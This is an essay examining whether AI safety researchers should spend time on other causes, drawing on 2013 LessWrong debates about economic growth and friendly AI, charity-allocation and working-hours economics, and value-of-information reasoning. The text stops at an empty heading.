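# Should AI safety researchers engage with other causes? Mission focus against broad knowledge

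## What does the question ask, and where did it come from?

AI safety is the work of preventing highly capable artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. The people who do this work could also give their time, skills and opinions to other causes, such as economic growth, global health or animal welfare. Some of them practise mission focus, which means giving all their discretionary working effort to one cause. Others read widely, take positions on public questions and help where they can. Since at least 2011 they have disagreed about which policy does more to prevent an AI disaster, and about whether preventing one is the only thing that should count.

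Early writing on the subject uses two terms that are now less common. Friendly AI (FAI) is a highly capable AI whose goals are reliably good for people; the nearest term today is aligned AI. Unfriendly AI (UFAI) is a highly capable AI whose goals conflict with human survival or welfare. Both terms describe an AI's goals, so a courteous system can still be unfriendly, as can one whose designers meant well but got its goals slightly wrong.

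The question is pressing because some people believe machine superintelligence will arrive this century and determine the future of the planet. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), reached this conclusion in *So You Want to Save the World*, an essay that LessWrong users were citing by July 2012. He relied on a condensed argument by Daniel Dewey. Dewey argued that an "intelligence explosion", a rapid run of self-improvement, is very likely because hardware and software keep improving, human intelligence is far below the upper limit, and most AIs would have reason to make themselves more intelligent. He also argued that human values are complex and fragile, so an AI will share few of them unless its designers work hard to build them in. The explosion will therefore go badly by default, though a good outcome is probably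 possible if researchers solve certain technical problems first. Muehlhauser also cited an earlier observation that AI could destroy humanity or, if its makers got it right, protect humanity from every other extinction risk.

Someone who accepts every step of Dewey's argument will think the value of almost any other cause depends on how AI turns out. A richer or healthier world counts for much less if unfriendly AI then ends it, and friendly AI could presumably do much of the work of making the world richer and healthier. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay, uses an asteroid as a stand-in for AI: "Almost everything else you care about is downstream of the asteroid not hitting." On this view an hour spent on another cause looks wasted, but it is wasted only if spending it on AI safety could have changed the outcome. A person may accept the whole argument and still doubt that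 their own hours could.

The belief was already troubling people before anyone asked the question in general form. In 2010 the mathematical physicist John Baez gave up his research on quantum gravity and began interviewing people to help him decide what to do instead. One of them was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, who thought environmentalism would waste Baez's talents, partly because millions of bright people were already working on it. Baez followed only part of this advice. In a comment under *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, he wrote that the interview had helped him decide against environmentalism "in the customary sense", but he chose his own Azimuth Project, which included new mathematics for understanding complex systems, rather than moving to friendly AI.

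A LessWrong user who posts as XiXiDu suspected him of rationalising, but later described a similar difficulty of his own in *What To Do* (XiXiDu, 2011). XiXiDu thought the case for friendly AI was very strong and felt that he ought to overcome every interest that neither contributed to the research nor earned money for it, but he did not want to live that way. Another user replied that people who care a great deal about health in poor countries mostly keep their other projects, and advised him to find a compromise between his competing desires and pursue both well.

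### The exchange of June 2013

The general question came up two years later, in a discussion that began with economics. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked readers of LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI risk, whether a world whose economy grew at 1% a year would be more likely than one growing at 4% to get friendly AI before unfriendly AI. He leaned towards yes, because slower growth would leave more time to build friendly AI, the harder of the two tasks.

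At least one reader did not see why friendly AI should be harder to build than unfriendly AI, and supposed that the two would have much the same abilities and differ only in their goals. A user called knb answered that the builders of a friendly AI must understand the whole system well enough to be sure that it will keep the values they gave it. A team can also build a powerful system from parts that nobody fully understands, but that system will almost certainly be unfriendly, because friendly designs are a tiny fraction of all possible minds.

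The post drew 175 comments. When one reader objected that slowing technology would do enormous collateral damage, Yudkowsky replied that he did not want to divert resources from friendly AI research to slowing the economy. He wanted to know whether a good and ethical person should turn down chances to join groups that were trying to speed it up. Readers then looked for ways that joining might still help the mission. NancyLebovitz wondered whether a reputation for good ideas about growth would improve the odds of friendly AI, which Yudkowsky called "a rather fragile causal pathway". Another user, ialdabaoth, suggested that inside knowledge of where growth was coming from might lead to profitable investments that could fund research.

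In this branch of the discussion, a user called Epiphany proposed a question they thought was better. If someone's mission is to save the world from UFAI, should that person "expend time and resources attempting to determine what stance to take on other causes"? Epiphany gave two reasons to doubt that the person should.

One argument is about time. However capable a person is of learning several subjects, the same time and energy put into friendly AI would, "in theory", do more for friendly AI. Epiphany counted both the effort of reaching a good decision about the other cause and the effort of taking part in it afterwards, and asked what else that effort could achieve. The argument applies equally to a polymath who would always reach the right answer on growth.

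The other argument is about competence. Epiphany had become more aware of limits to how good she or he could be at subjects outside a speciality, and suggested that Yudkowsky might find the same if he thought about it. An unnamed acquaintance, one of the most intelligent people Epiphany had met, had once said about a different subject, "I just know enough to get myself in trouble." The worry is that people judging matters outside their speciality will be wrong and know too little to notice. More free time would not remove this worry, because a retired theorist could still misjudge monetary policy.

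The two arguments are independent, so answering one does not answer the other. The argument from time mostly doesn't apply to someone who studies economics only on evenings they would never have spent on research, but the argument from competence still does. A trained economist who has moved into AI safety may judge economic questions well, but still loses the research time. Epiphany's only evidence for either claim was personal experience and the acquaintance's remark, given in a passing comment that has a score of 3 points.

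The argument from time also fits Yudkowsky's case less well than it first appears to. He asked about growth because he thought it might change the odds of friendly AI, and he called it a good parameter to have a grasp on. If he was right, studying growth was partly work on the mission, and the argument has to compare two uses of an hour that both serve friendly AI. Epiphany's own comments in the thread support this. In a separate comment, she or he doubted that a slowdown would favour friendly AI, then argued that people were a better point of leverage than the economy and that MIRI could try to draw talented and cooperative workers away from unfriendly projects. That is a claim about priorities within the mission, and it would be hard to make without giving growth at least some thought.

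In the same discussion, Mitchell_Porter asked, with some irony, whether Earths with dumber politicians, an anti-intellectual culture or "less missionary rationalism" would have a better chance at friendly AI. He then asked how much time people should spend thinking about such questions, and how much time they should spend thinking about that. Yudkowsky answered the questions about politicians, culture and rationalism, but not the two about time.

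### Four kinds of engagement

Epiphany mentioned both deciding on a stance and taking part in activities, which are different things. Here, engagement with another cause can take four forms: learning about it, forming a judgment on it, speaking publicly about it, and acting for or against it. The growth discussion includes an example of each.

Researchers can engage with another cause by learning about it. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, took up Yudkowsky's argument in a post, *Economic growth and parallelization of work* (Grace, 2013). She examined how the speed of economic growth affects different kinds of research, because a claim about AI safety depended on it. This took her some hours but did not commit her to any position on economic policy.

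Yudkowsky grew up assuming that growth was good, and he still thought this was an excellent first approximation for a world of steady technological progress. But he tentatively concluded that growth was bad in a world where friendly and unfriendly AI were in a race.

He also had some ideas for raising a country's growth rate, including a grid of all-electric robotic cars, and had considered collecting them in a post. He expected the post to be mainly entertaining, with only a tiny chance of influencing anyone. Even so, he felt somewhat inhibited about publishing proposals that he thought would leave everyone worse off if they succeeded.

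Other effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) were working directly to increase growth. Joining them, or refusing to on principle, would have counted as acting.

An argument against one of these need not count against the others. Yudkowsky's inhibition was a reason to keep quiet about robotic cars, but he had it only because he had already formed a judgment about growth. The argument from competence is a reason to avoid confident judgment, but hardly a reason to avoid learning, since people usually become competent by learning (though the acquaintance's remark warns about people who stop too early). In *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, the astronomer who finds the asteroid also tweets about zoning reform. The essay allows that she may well be right about zoning, but objects to the effect of her tweets on people who are deciding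 whether to believe in the asteroid. Reading about zoning, even every night, would not have that effect.

A tweet takes a minute to write, so the objection that other causes use up research time barely applies to it, but it may considerably affect its audience. Privately studying models of growth for a month takes a month of research time and doesn't change anyone's opinion of the field. Someone who says only that AI safety researchers should "stay out of" other causes hasn't said which of these activities they object to.

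The four are partly linked. Acting well usually requires a judgment, and a judgment usually requires some learning, so a good argument against learning would count against more than an argument against speaking would. But people can act with hardly any learning if they rely on someone else's judgment. For example, a researcher may read for ten minutes and then give to a malaria charity on an evaluator's recommendation. People also can't always decline to judge. In an election, citizens who have never studied economics must still choose between candidates with different economic policies or stay at home.

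### Who counts as an AI safety researcher?

Epiphany's comment contrasted other causes with work on friendly AI, which most people at the time understood narrowly. Muehlhauser wrote that the world "must be saved by mathematicians, computer scientists, and philosophers". He listed specialised problems for them, including a decision theory for agents that can rewrite their own decision procedures, a way for an AI to keep its goals when its understanding of the world changes, and a method for working out what people would want if they knew more. He thought most other people could help best by donating, and that a philanthropic banker could do more good than a charity worker. On this view, the case for specialisation is strong because few people could do the theoretical work, and an hour that one of them spent on something else was hard to replace.

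The field was small enough that one meeting could cover its strategy. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records such a meeting, in which Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky explained MIRI's plans to three outsiders: the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the friendliness of AI on its own and that he did not expect this to change, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". The first step was to gather people who could map the theoretical problems.

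Even then, Muehlhauser's own list was somewhat broader than the call for mathematicians suggests. It had a long section on strategy, with questions about forecasting technology, avoiding an arms race, raising funds, teaching people to reason better, and dealing with governments and corporations. He left open whether AI was more urgent than synthetic biology. Some of these questions overlap with what other people would call separate causes.

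One reader of the essay drew the boundary much wider, arguing that reforming elections, campaign finance and corporate governance was itself part of saving the world, because corporations and governments would probably be the first to build powerful AI. The reader admitted having thought these reforms important before constructing the argument, and invited others to discount it as a possible rationalisation. The admission is useful because almost any cause has some route by which it might affect AI, and the people best placed to find that route are those who already care about the cause.

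Since then the occupations have multiplied. People now work on AI safety inside the companies that build the most capable systems, in institutes that test them or study policy, at foundations that fund the work, and in campaigns. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now identify only as people working on AI safety. They are building organisations, pools of talent and political alliances on a scale that its author thinks is incompatible with attachment to a niche ideology. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them have supported its campaign on binding regulation and the risk of extinction. These are the campaigners' own figures. The group reaches politicians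 by cold email and the public through advertisements. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticises the technical community for raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn public anxiety into political action.

"AI safety researcher" is therefore a loose name for several jobs, and Epiphany's two arguments apply to them unequally. A theorist working on self-modifying agents can probably ignore housing policy for years without harming the theory. A campaigner who briefs legislators has to know something about the other issues they care about, and also has the most to lose from an ill-judged remark on those issues. Someone at a foundation who must divide a budget between AI safety and pandemic preparedness forms judgments about another cause as part of the job.

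## What does time spent on another cause cost, and when is it worth it?

Epiphany's argument from time is about opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same time or money. A theorist who spends a week reading about trade policy gives up whatever a week of research would have achieved. That could be a lot or almost nothing, depending on the week, and the reading might be useful enough to make up for it. The argument is inconclusive without at least rough estimates of both the loss and the gain.

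### Landsburg's case for a single charity

The clearest argument for exclusive focus comes from writing about charity. In *Giving your all*, a column for the online magazine Slate, the economist Steven Landsburg (1997) argued that small donors who care only about the recipients should give everything to one charity.

His argument depends on marginal value, which here is the good that one more dollar does given what a charity already has. Suppose a donor has D dollars, and that one more dollar does an amount of good *a* at CARE, which fights poverty, and *b* at the American Cancer Society. If the donor gives x dollars to CARE and the rest to the cancer society, then:

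Good done = ax + b(D − x)

= bD + (a − b)x

If *a* is larger than *b*, the total keeps rising until x equals D, so the cancer society should get nothing.

The derivation holds only if *a* and *b* stay the same however the donor divides the money, and they will if the gift is tiny compared with the problem. Econlib (2008) gives the exception: a donor who is both extremely wealthy and extremely generous might do so much for the most important cause that it becomes the second most important. For everyone else, if CARE was the better choice for the first $100, it is still the better choice for the next $100, because the first gift has hardly reduced the number of hungry children. Landsburg also asked donors to imagine hearing that he was about to give CARE $100. He bet that his gift would not make them switch from CARE to the cancer society, and their own first $100 shouldn't either.

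The instinct to divide gifts may come from investing, where diversification is good advice. As the charity evaluator GiveWell (2007) explained, it makes sense for investors to spread their risk because they suffer much more when their savings fall from $100,000 to zero than from $200,000 to $100,000, but charitable gifts have no such diminishing returns unless they are very large. The arithmetic still holds under uncertainty, since *a* and *b* can be best guesses, but it leaves out the moral questions raised by uncertainty about which cause is best.

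The argument for giving all of one's donations to a single charity also applies to hours and causes, where it supports mission focus. One person's working year is a small part of what AI safety needs, so the thousandth hour should go to the same cause as the first. In 2013 a single theorist was a noticeable fraction of the field, but even then a week of one person's work could hardly have used up the valuable problems.

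### Are hours like dollars?

If Landsburg's reasoning applied to every use of time, parents would seem to be wrong to have a job or a second child.

Landsburg's own column contains a good reply. He thought it a bad idea to spend all one's leisure time playing golf, because two hours go a long way towards getting enough exercise, and something else may then deserve attention. No ordinary donation makes comparable progress against world hunger. Much of family life is like golf in this respect, since a second dinner is worth very little once a parent has cooked the first. This reply justifies time for children, jobs and hobbies, but not for a second large cause, because a researcher can't finish preventing an AI disaster in a few days and then move on to malaria.

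A more relevant difference between hours and dollars is that the last hour of a long day is usually less productive than the first, while the last dollar of a gift buys as much as the first. A mathematician who can think clearly for five hours a day might lose no research by spending a sixth hour on something else. Returns diminish because the person tires, so they would diminish even if the cause could absorb unlimited work.

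Tired researchers give up less research when they help another cause, but they usually help it less too. Someone who is too tired for mathematics may also be too tired for economics. A tired hour can do a lot of good for little lost research only if the other work draws on abilities that the research hasn't worn out, or demands so little that tiredness doesn't matter.

Economists have measured how output changes with hours, mostly in jobs where output is easy to count. Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, reanalysed records from British munitions factories in the First World War. Men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week, and a government committee had sent investigators to find out whether such hours produced more munitions. The main data are 122 weekly observations, mostly from 1916, of four groups in one large factory. Their working weeks ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours.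 The largest group was about 100 women who turned fuze bodies.

Below 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Above 49, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. At 70 hours, people produced about as much as they did at 56. Working without a rest day lowered weekly output by about 10%, even when total hours were the same. By Pencavel's estimate, six days of eight hours produced slightly more than seven days of ten.

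These results are less helpful to a tired researcher who works standard hours. A working year of 2,000 hours is 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, which is below the threshold. On Pencavel's curve, losing an hour from that year reduces output by a full hour's worth, and only someone who already works 55 or 60 hours a week would lose less.

The curve is also very weak evidence about research. The work was physical, and the factories paid most of the workers by the piece. Pencavel conceded that a study with so few observations might seem "almost anecdotal", and he expected the threshold to vary from job to job. In a separate set of 43 women who did heavy work on shells, he found no clear threshold, although most of them worked fewer than 49 hours. According to a summary on the commercial website soon.works (*Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?*), a more recent call-centre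 study by Collewet and Sauermann (2017) also found no threshold: when an agent worked 1% more hours in a day, the agent handled about 0.9% more calls. Proving theorems is not much like either job, since a theorist may get nowhere for a month and then have the important idea on a walk. These studies don't rule out a threshold of 25 hours a week for mathematics.

Evenings can also be useful for recovery, even if nobody would have done research in them. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, returned to the munitions workers and examined their hours in adjacent weeks. He hypothesized that a long week both tires people and leaves them too little time to recover before the next one. If something similar is true of researchers, a person who fills every evening with a second cause may be less productive in their research the following week. The effect will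 depend on whether the second cause feels like more work.

Skill growth, by contrast, is a reason to concentrate on one cause. People improve with practice, so an hour of research today also makes later hours more productive. Someone who loses 40 hours now stays 40 hours behind in experience. If their useful career ends at a fixed date, perhaps because powerful AI arrives, they in effect lose their last 40 hours, when they would have been most skilled. A researcher who expects to become twice as productive over a decade should therefore count a lost week as about two weeks of work at their current productivity.

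This loss is still modest for one week, but it becomes severe for someone who divides a whole career between causes. If productivity rose in direct proportion to accumulated practice, a researcher who worked half the hours would produce only a quarter of the total output. That assumption is extreme and ignores anything learned elsewhere that helps the research, but it shows why spending half one's time on another cause might reduce research output by much more than half.

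### What is it worth to learn something?

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, worked out a way of valuing information in a 1966 paper, which Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, reprint. To find what a piece of information is worth, take the expected value of the best choice after learning it, then subtract the expected value of the best choice now:

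Value of information = expected value of the best choice after learning − expected value of the best choice now

If a person would make the same choice whatever they learned, the two terms are equal and the information has no value for that decision, though it may still be interesting.

Howard's main example is a company bidding for a contract. The work could cost it anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid could be anything from 0 to 2, with every value in each range equally likely. Without more information, the company should bid 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost in advance would raise the expected profit by only 1/96, while learning the rival's bid would double it to 54/96.

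The range for the rival's bid is only twice as wide as the range for the company's own cost, but the bid is 27 times as valuable to know. If the company knows the rival's bid, it can bid just below it, or stay out if the price is too low. Knowing only its own cost doesn't tell it whether it will win. So the value of information depends on what people can do with it, as well as on how uncertain they are.

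In a sequel the next year, Howard showed that information can be worth having even if it often turns out badly. Learning the cost would not change the company's profit in 19 cases out of 32, would reduce it in 7, and would increase it in only 6, but those gains are large enough to make the expected value positive.

An AI safety researcher may be very unsure about the effects of a minimum wage and still gain almost nothing from studying them, because none of their decisions depends on the answer. Studying a question that determines where a large grant goes may be very useful, even to someone who is only slightly unsure of the answer.

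### A worked example

Let R be the value of one year of research by a typical AI safety researcher, and suppose that a year contains 2,000 working hours. Spending forty of those hours studying another cause loses research worth 40/2,000 of R, or 0.02R. If the researcher is tired during those hours and only a quarter as productive, the loss is 0.005R. These figures are illustrative.

Suppose a bench researcher, someone who works on technical problems and doesn't direct other people's work, is considering spending 40 hours studying another cause. The study has a 10% chance of changing one of their choices, and the change would be worth 0.01R. For a funder who directs grants worth 50R, the same 40 hours have a 5% chance of changing how they divide the money, and the change would be worth 5R, a tenth of the total.

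| | Bench researcher | Funder |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 40 hours | 0.02R (0.005R if tired) | 0.02R |
| Chance of changing a choice | 10% | 5% |
| Value of the change | 0.01R | 5R |
| Expected gain | 0.001R | 0.25R |
| Chance needed to break even | Impossible (50% if tired) | 0.4% |

The funder should do the study, but the bench researcher should skip it. Even when the researcher is tired, their time is worth five times as much as the study. When they are fresh, their time is worth more than the study would be even if it were guaranteed to change their choice.

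The value of the choice affects the result most. It is 500 times larger for the funder, which easily outweighs the funder's lower chance of changing anything, which is half as high. The difference between fresh and tired hours is only a factor of four, too small to change either answer. People who disagree about whether researchers should study other causes therefore don't need to settle how much fatigue matters.

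The funder's result is also fairly robust. The example values the funder's hours at the same rate as a researcher's, which may be too low. If the funder's work normally adds 5R of value in a year, forty hours of it would be worth 0.1R, and the study would still be worth doing. The funder might also change the grants for the worse. If one change in three were a mistake that did as much harm as a good change does good, the expected gain would fall from 0.25R to about 0.08R. That is still more than the 0.02R of work given up at a researcher's rate, but less than the 0.1R given up at the higher rate. A funder whose time is very valuable should therefore care a lot about how reliable their judgment is in unfamiliar fields.

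The length of the study is the easiest input for the bench researcher to change. Studying for two hours takes 0.001R away from research, which equals the expected gain from the full 40 hours. The first two hours won't capture all of that gain, but people often learn more in their first hours on a new subject than in later ones, and two hours may be enough to find out whether any decision depends on it. A short look when the researcher is tired could be worthwhile even if the full study is not.

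The answer for the bench researcher also changes if the study could affect a larger choice. Suppose there is a 10% chance that studying the other subject would show they should spend the coming year on a different research problem, and that switching would be worth 0.5R. The expected gain from the study would be 0.05R, so they should do it in their best hours.

### Findings that reverse a plan

Information is most valuable when it would reverse a large decision. In an Oxford talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) used the term "crucial consideration" for an idea or argument that would overturn a plan's direction rather than just adjust it. He imagined a hiker who is working out how much water to pour away to travel faster, and then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose. The reasoning about water no longer matters, because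 the hiker may be walking the wrong way.

The best argument for looking outside one's speciality is that one's work may be aimed in the wrong direction. A researcher who never looks could spend ten years getting better at something that doesn't help, or that makes matters worse. Bostrom gives the example of a secretary who sets up a mailing list for a computer science department. The list saves everyone time, but if the department's main effect on the world is to speed up AI, the list might do harm on balance.

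But one such discovery may not settle the matter. Bostrom described "deliberation ladders", in which each new argument reverses the previous conclusion. Nanotechnology could bring better medicine and clean energy, so we should fund it. It could also produce terrible weapons, so we shouldn't. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will develop it anyway, so we should fund it after all. But responsible people are already ahead, and extra money would only leave less time to prepare. Bostrom continued through several more reversals and saw no clear reason to think the last one was final.

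He therefore advised people to assume that changes in expected value are probably smaller than they first appear, and to avoid hasty actions that they can't undo. For example, suppose a new argument implies that a funder would gain 5R by moving some grants, but there is a 40% chance that the argument is wrong and that moving them would lose 5R. The expected gain is then 1R, a fifth of what the argument implied.

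Bostrom and Howard appear to disagree about what is worth studying. Bostrom thought it useful to work out whether we want more or less of something, such as faster computers or economic growth, even before knowing how to affect it. (He found the answer for growth "very difficult to tell".) By Howard's formula, information that changes no choice has no value. These views are compatible if the information might guide later choices, or other people's. Bostrom did this kind of analysis for a living, and anyone who heard the talk could use the results. Someone who studies the same question without telling anyone should count only the information's value to their own decisions.

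People probably overestimate the chance that studying another cause will change what they do, although the evidence for this is mostly common experience. One reason is that they consider only whether they will learn something surprising. They must also believe it, and then act on it despite their job, their skills and their colleagues' expectations. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a surprise, a 50% chance that they then believe it, and a 25% chance that they then act on it. The chance of a changed decision is 5%. People who already want to read about a subject can also easily overestimate these chances.

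A researcher can check for this by writing down, before starting, which finding would lead to which change. If nothing comes to mind, the chance is probably much lower than 10%. It may also help to count how many of the last ten subjects they studied for the mission changed a decision.

### Rest and motivation

The calculation so far assumes that people can move hours freely from one use to another. But people get tired and discouraged, and some want to help a particular person or animal as well as the world in general.

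Landsburg thought that donors who spread their gifts among ten charities were mostly giving for their own satisfaction. Yudkowsky accepted that people need some of this satisfaction, and in *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* (2009) he advised them to seek it deliberately. "Fuzzies" are warm feelings about having helped, and "utilons" are units of actual good. Holding a door open for someone takes very little time and can produce a lot of fuzzies, while the most effective donation may produce hardly any. He recommended getting each from whatever provides the most of it for the time or money spent, because an activity that has to provide both will probably be mediocre at both.

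On this advice, a researcher who wants to feel useful might spend Saturday morning at an animal shelter without worrying whether shelters are the best way to help animals. They should be slower to spend 40 hours forming a view on monetary policy, because that takes much longer and few people find it emotionally rewarding.

Julia Wise, a longstanding member of the effective altruism movement, made a related point in *You have more than one goal, and that's fine* (2019). When she gives to a friend's fundraiser, she does it to support the friend, and she doesn't pretend that it is the most effective way to improve the world. Cost-effectiveness is the right test for her separate goal of doing as much good as possible. Her point also answers the worry about parents with two children more directly than the golf example does, because the parents aren't trying to maximise one thing and failing.

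Some time on other causes might also help the mission. *On giving to charity*, a reply to Landsburg by the journalist Felix Salmon, attacked the assumption that a donor has a fixed amount to give. Salmon argued that charitable giving is not purely selfless, and that there would be much less of it if it were. The amount a donor gives, Landsburg's D, might therefore shrink if donors had to follow Landsburg's advice. Effort at work may shrink in the same way, since a person who must give up every other concern to work on AI safety may do less of it, or leave.

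Even a small effect on retention could justify the time. Suppose that spending 40 hours a year on another cause lowered a researcher's chance of quitting that year from 10% to 9%, and that anyone who quits would otherwise have done ten more years of research. The expected gain would be a tenth of a year's research, five times what the researcher would have done in those 40 hours. These figures are invented, and a researcher who loves the other cause has an obvious motive to believe something like them. They should at least ask whether a holiday would reduce their chance of quitting as much.

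Reading about economic growth for pleasure is leisure, like reading a novel, so a researcher doesn't need a 5% chance of redirecting a grant to justify it. But if they would rather read the novel, and are studying growth because they think their work requires an opinion on it, they should count the hours as work.

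## Does someone working on AI safety need a view on economic growth?

Economic growth is an unusual second cause for an AI safety researcher, because people in the field have argued both that it makes an AI disaster more likely and that it makes one less likely. Ignoring a large effect in either direction may be a serious mistake, but a negligible effect doesn't justify months of study.

### Why slower growth might buy time

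Yudkowsky based his 2013 argument on the difference between serial and parallel work. Serial work has steps that must be done in order, as when a mathematician can't tell which theorem to attempt until they have proved the last one. A thousand mathematicians may not finish such work much faster than ten. In parallel work, many people can do different parts at once, so a thousand people can label a million photographs far faster than ten can.

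He thought building friendly AI would take a lot of serial work. Its builders would need a theory of stable self-improvement to explain how an AI can keep rewriting itself without losing its original goals, and they might also struggle to give it the right goals. Both problems seemed to him mathematical, with each insight depending on earlier ones. Large teams could build an unfriendly AI from separate pieces without that theory, and they would probably also benefit more from computing power than the builders of friendly AI would.

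Economic growth gives both friendly and unfriendly AI projects more people, money and computers, but the builders of unfriendly AI can make better use of them. Yudkowsky therefore preferred a world in which the deadline for solving friendly AI was 2055 to one in which it was 2035. Suppose the theory of friendly AI needs 30 insights, each of which takes a year of thought and depends on the one before. If unfriendly AI is 40 years away, the theorists finish with ten years to spare. If faster growth brings it forward to 20 years, they will have only 20 of the insights, even if they can hire more people.

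Grace accepted the other assumptions for the sake of argument but thought growth would have the opposite effect on serial work. If the economy grows without much growth in population, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have done in parallel, and does more before a newcomer has to learn the subject from scratch. Robotic cars and better coffee lids, for example, both give people more time to think. She saw growth as more like slowing time down than speeding it up, because everyone can do more in a year.

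In the example, if growth halves both the deadline and the time each insight takes, the theorists finish in 15 years, five years before the deadline. They would miss it only if each insight still took more than eight months.

The disagreement is partly about whether growth speeds up thinking. Growth has certainly made it faster to look up papers and check calculations. But a theorist who already spends their best five hours a day on a problem may gain little from a shorter commute, and nobody knows how to produce insights faster. Grace's argument also applies less well when growth comes from having more researchers rather than more productive ones.

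Yudkowsky had anticipated some simpler replies. A richer world would have more money for friendly AI research and more geniuses to do it, but the rest of the AI field would also get more of both, and he thought most of that field was working towards unfriendly AI. Growth might bring forward technology for making people more intelligent, but it would leave less time both before and after that technology arrived. Almost any benefit can make growth look good if the shorter deadline is ignored.

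### What has to run on the calendar?

In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, offered another argument for slower growth, one that doesn't depend on serial work. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and the world currently does 10 units a year on unfriendly AI and 1 on friendly AI. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If growth raises both kinds of work by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. Wei Dai worried that this would leave much less time for something that might change the outcome.

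His example also shows why economic growth alone doesn't determine which kind of AI arrives first. Friendly AI research gets a tenth as much work as unfriendly AI in both worlds, so it has reached about 100 of its 2,000 units when unfriendly AI arrives, whether that takes 35 years or 100. The extra 65 years help only if something useful happens at a pace that doesn't depend on economic growth.

Yudkowsky suggested that the effective altruist and rationalist movements, which he expected to provide much of the help, were growing faster than the economy. Suppose work on friendly AI grows by 10% a year regardless of economic growth. In the stagnant world, the researchers finish after about 56 years, well before unfriendly AI arrives. In the growing world, they have done only about 270 units of work when unfriendly AI arrives in year 35.

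That result is sensitive to an assumption that a user called owencb questioned. A growing economy presumably helps such movements grow too, and the result depends on how much. To finish within 35 years, friendly AI research would have to grow by about 18% a year instead of 10%, so five extra percentage points of economic growth would have to add about eight points to the research's growth rate. Owencb guessed that each point of economic growth would add something to that rate, but less than a full point, in which case economic growth would still be harmful here. Owencb was more confident in the first part of that guess than in the second.

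Owencb also had a reason to expect safety work to respond more strongly to economic growth. AI safety has little short-term commercial value, which makes it something of a luxury, and a more prosperous society may spend proportionally more on luxuries. Ordinary AI research makes money and can attract funding even in a poor year. Owencb added that mathematicians already have ways of dividing serial work, such as peer review, and that Yudkowsky seemed to assume the people then working on friendly AI would do a reasonable proportion of all the safety work. If later recruits would do most of it, the field's growth would matter more than extra years for its founders.

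Other readers objected to treating growth as a single quantity. A user called Kawoomba pointed out that research is such a small part of the world economy that almost anything could outweigh the effect of growth on it. A cold war between China and the United States, for example, would slow growth but greatly speed up research on technologies with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed that research was a small enough share for this to happen. The answer to his question depends on the kind of growth, so a researcher asked to support a particular policy would need to know how that policy affected AI.

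### Splitting the argument into steps

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the effect was worth worrying about even if Yudkowsky was right about its direction. He divided the argument into five claims and didn't see how anyone could defend a probability above one half for any of them. He put the probability that all five were true below 1%, and Yudkowsky replied with his own odds.

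| Claim | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI is friendly matters more than anything else for future welfare | At most 1/2 | 5:1 to 10:1 in favour |
| This will happen quite soon, and relevant work has begun | At most 1/2 | Not relevant |
| The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals | At most 1/2 | 2:1 to 4:1 in favour, combined with the next claim |
| The theory is harder than unfriendly AI mainly because the work is serial | At most 1/2 | See above |
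| A 1% boost to the economy this year noticeably affects how parallel AI work is | At most 1/2 | 10:1 or better in favour |

Five probabilities of 50% multiply to about 3%, so Christiano must have thought at least one of the claims was less than 50% likely. Yudkowsky's odds multiply to between 50% and 66%, although he did not multiply them himself. This large gap comes from moderate disagreements about each step and from Yudkowsky's decisions to drop one claim and merge two others.

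Yudkowsky thought this method was misleading because almost anything looks improbable once someone has split it into enough steps. He called the error the "unpacking fallacy". A sceptic could list dozens of steps supposedly needed for a moon landing, give each a modest probability and conclude that a landing is practically impossible. Some of those steps would be unnecessary, and the list would leave out other routes to the same result. The sceptic might also forget that later steps become more likely once earlier ones have succeeded. Yudkowsky added that people should also split the opposite conclusion into steps, which might make it look even less probable.

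Christiano denied committing a fallacy. Many things that happened really were unlikely beforehand, and somebody winning a lottery doesn't make any particular ticket a good bet. He also thought the opposite of Yudkowsky's story couldn't be split up in the same way, because the story is true only if every link holds but can be false in many ways.

Muehlhauser asked a colleague, Chris Hallquist, to spend a few hours finding out whether psychologists had studied the effect. Hallquist reported that in experiments by Tversky and Koehler (1994), people rated death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" as more probable than death from "natural causes", though the two mean the same thing. Stanford physicians made a similar mistake about a hypothetical patient. But these experiments split an event into alternatives, any one of which would be enough, while Christiano had split an argument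 into steps that must all be true. Nick Beckstead, another reader, noted that the results show that people are inconsistent, but not which way of asking gives the better answer.

The experiments therefore don't settle who was right. Yudkowsky's advice about checking for unnecessary steps and missing routes is good, and it also applies to his own argument. Christiano listed several other ways AI might go. For instance, two approaches might look equally promising when only one happens to be safe, or safety might depend on solving one specific problem before a certain date. In most of these cases, he thought, having more people work in parallel would do no harm, and in some it would help. He compared Yudkowsky's view to the idea that adding engineers to a dam project makes them less likely to understand the dam before they build it.

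### How large is the effect?

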